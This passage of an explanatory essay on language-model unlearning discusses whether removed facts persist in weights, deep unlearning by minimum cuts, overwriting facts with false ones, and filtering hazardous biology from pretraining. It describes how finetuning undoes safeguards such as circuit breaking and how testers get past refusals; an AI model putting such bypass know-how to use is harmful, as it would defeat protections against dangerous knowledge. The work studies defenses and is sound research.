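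A single shift, the same for every question, can hardly contain dozens of separate answers about birthplaces and book titles, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights. This is less surprising given that the main method in this study trained the models to reply that they didn't know. A method with a different aim might leave less of the information in the weights.

The result is also hard to classify under the rule that a belief is merely masked if a prompt can bring it out, and lost if only a change to the weights can, because Xiang and colleagues changed neither the weights nor the question. They only cancelled the effect of unlearning, so a dispositionalist could reasonably say that unlearning had masked the disposition, and that cancelling its effect was like taking the foam off the wine glass. A representationalist would point to the intact early layers, but would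 still need evidence that the model held their contents as true.

### Working the fact out again

Even if a fact is no longer stored in the weights, the model may be able to deduce it from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Harry Potter. If unlearning removes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, the model can still deduce it if it retains the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

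They call it deep unlearning when a model can no longer recall a fact or deduce it. Each chain of facts that leads to the target gets a confidence equal to that of its weakest link:

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t)$$

where $P$ is the chain and $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in each fact $t$ on it. The fact counts as deeply unlearned once the model's direct confidence in it and the confidence of every chain are at or below a chosen threshold.

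Their method, DUMIC, first searches for these chains. It prompts the model for facts about the subject, then about everything mentioned in the answers, and so on until it reaches the target. It also checks the middle layers for related names missing from the answers. It then discards chains that don't support the conclusion. Finally, it chooses a set of facts to unlearn that breaks every chain, picking the set with the lowest total model confidence. In graph theory this is called a minimum cut.

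Suppose the cake model has forgotten the 450°F figure but could still deduce it in two ways:

| Chain | Facts, with the model's confidence |
|---|---|
| By way of pizza | Cakes bake at the same temperature as pizza (0.90); pizza bakes at 450°F (0.95) |
| By way of old cookbooks | Old cookbooks say 350°F (0.98); the modern figure is 100 degrees higher (0.60) |

Unlearning all four facts would break both chains, with a total weight of 3.43. The lowest-weight cut removes one fact from each chain, for a total of $0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50$. In this example it removes the two invented claims and keeps the two true ones, but that isn't guaranteed, because the method selects facts by confidence rather than truth. To stop a model from deducing that Ron and Ginny are siblings, unlearning must make it forget who Ron's father is, who Ginny's father is, or both.

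Wang, Niu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and Gemma models with around 30 billion weights. When they unlearned only the target facts, the models could still reliably deduce them. Unlearning supporting facts as well made the forgetting much more thorough, and limiting these to the minimum cut avoided most of the damage caused by unlearning all of them. The search took about 80 seconds per fact.

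DUMIC can break only the chains of supporting facts that it finds. It also relies on ordinary unlearning methods to remove the facts it selects, and if those methods only suppress the facts, retraining might restore the whole chain. But it does address these chains, which methods aimed at single facts do not.

Developers who want to remove only the belief in the 450°F figure may not need to remove the model's ability to deduce it. A model that could deduce the figure but never had would only be disposed to believe it. But a single request for a cake recipe might prompt the deduction.

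### Overwriting a true fact with a false one

Developers can replace the information they want removed with false information, as Wang and colleagues did with instructions for dangerous tasks. Even when testers got past the altered model's refusals, it almost always gave the false instructions. Its general abilities stayed about the same.

The model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity must have kept either the inverse-square law or enough physics to reconstruct it, because it could still recognise the false law as an error. Putting the true account in the prompt is a less useful test of whether a model has kept the old fact. Wang and colleagues found that this reversed many multiple-choice answers, but the models could have been taking the answers from the prompt.

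Deeb and Roger's experiments with wrong answers provide more direct evidence. They trained models on false versions of facts learned in pretraining, such as wrong dates for historical events. When they retrained the models on the correct answers to some questions, the models also recovered most of the correct answers to the others. In that case, the true facts were still in the models, and the false ones had only overridden them.

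SDF might do better because it describes one consistent false world in thousands of documents, whereas Deeb and Roger trained on a short statement of every wrong option, so the model learned several conflicting dates for the same event. But when O'Brien and colleagues added scientific texts containing deliberate errors to the last stage of pretraining, this didn't clearly improve on leaving the true texts out, and it often raised the models' scores on the subject. They suspect that the texts helped the models guess, and that the errors never formed a coherent false picture because they had rewritten each text separately.

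Wang and colleagues suggest testing their own method more strictly by training the altered model to tell its original beliefs from the implanted ones. Suppose developers replaced 40 kitchen facts, including the temperature for cakes and the boiling time for eggs. They could train the model to pick out the true version of 20 of them, then test it on the other 20. If it did well, some trace of the original facts would have survived. A control model that never knew the true figures would need the same training and test, in case the true versions just look more plausible.

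If the model used 450°F for every cake and mentioned 350°F only as outdated advice, the old belief could be gone even if a trace of the 350°F figure survived. The gravity model is different because it goes back to the old law when it compares the two laws.

### Leaving the fact out from the start

The most direct way to make a model without certain knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They removed texts on a sensitive area of biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They flagged any document with at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the other, they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

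The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier work, these safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best of these safeguards.

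Circuit breaking, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on unwanted subjects. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with filtering in an open-book test, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. The filtered models did well, but the models with circuit breaking often failed.

A circuit-broken model's failure to use information in its prompt is an advantage for safety, because a filtered model can use dangerous information that it finds with a search tool. But the failure is also evidence that circuit breaking does something other than remove knowledge. Someone who has never heard of baking can still read "350°F" off a recipe card, so ignorance alone wouldn't stop a model from giving an answer that is in its prompt. Something must be interfering with how the model handles the subject. Open-book questions, which supply the answer in the prompt, would therefore be a useful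 addition to any test of unlearning.

Filtering requires developers to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run, and it can't help with a model that already exists. It works better for specialised subjects than for common knowledge such as baking temperatures. O'Brien and colleagues tested fairly small models on factual questions.

A possible compromise is distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate an existing one. O'Brien and colleagues describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who distilled models on filtered data to remove unwanted abilities. If the new model starts from random weights, it can learn only what the old model's outputs convey, so knowledge that is suppressed in the old model but still in its weights can be absent from the new one. Lee's group tested this only on models with up to 500 million weights and with up to 500 steps of retraining,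 so it isn't yet clear how well it would work on larger models or against longer retraining.
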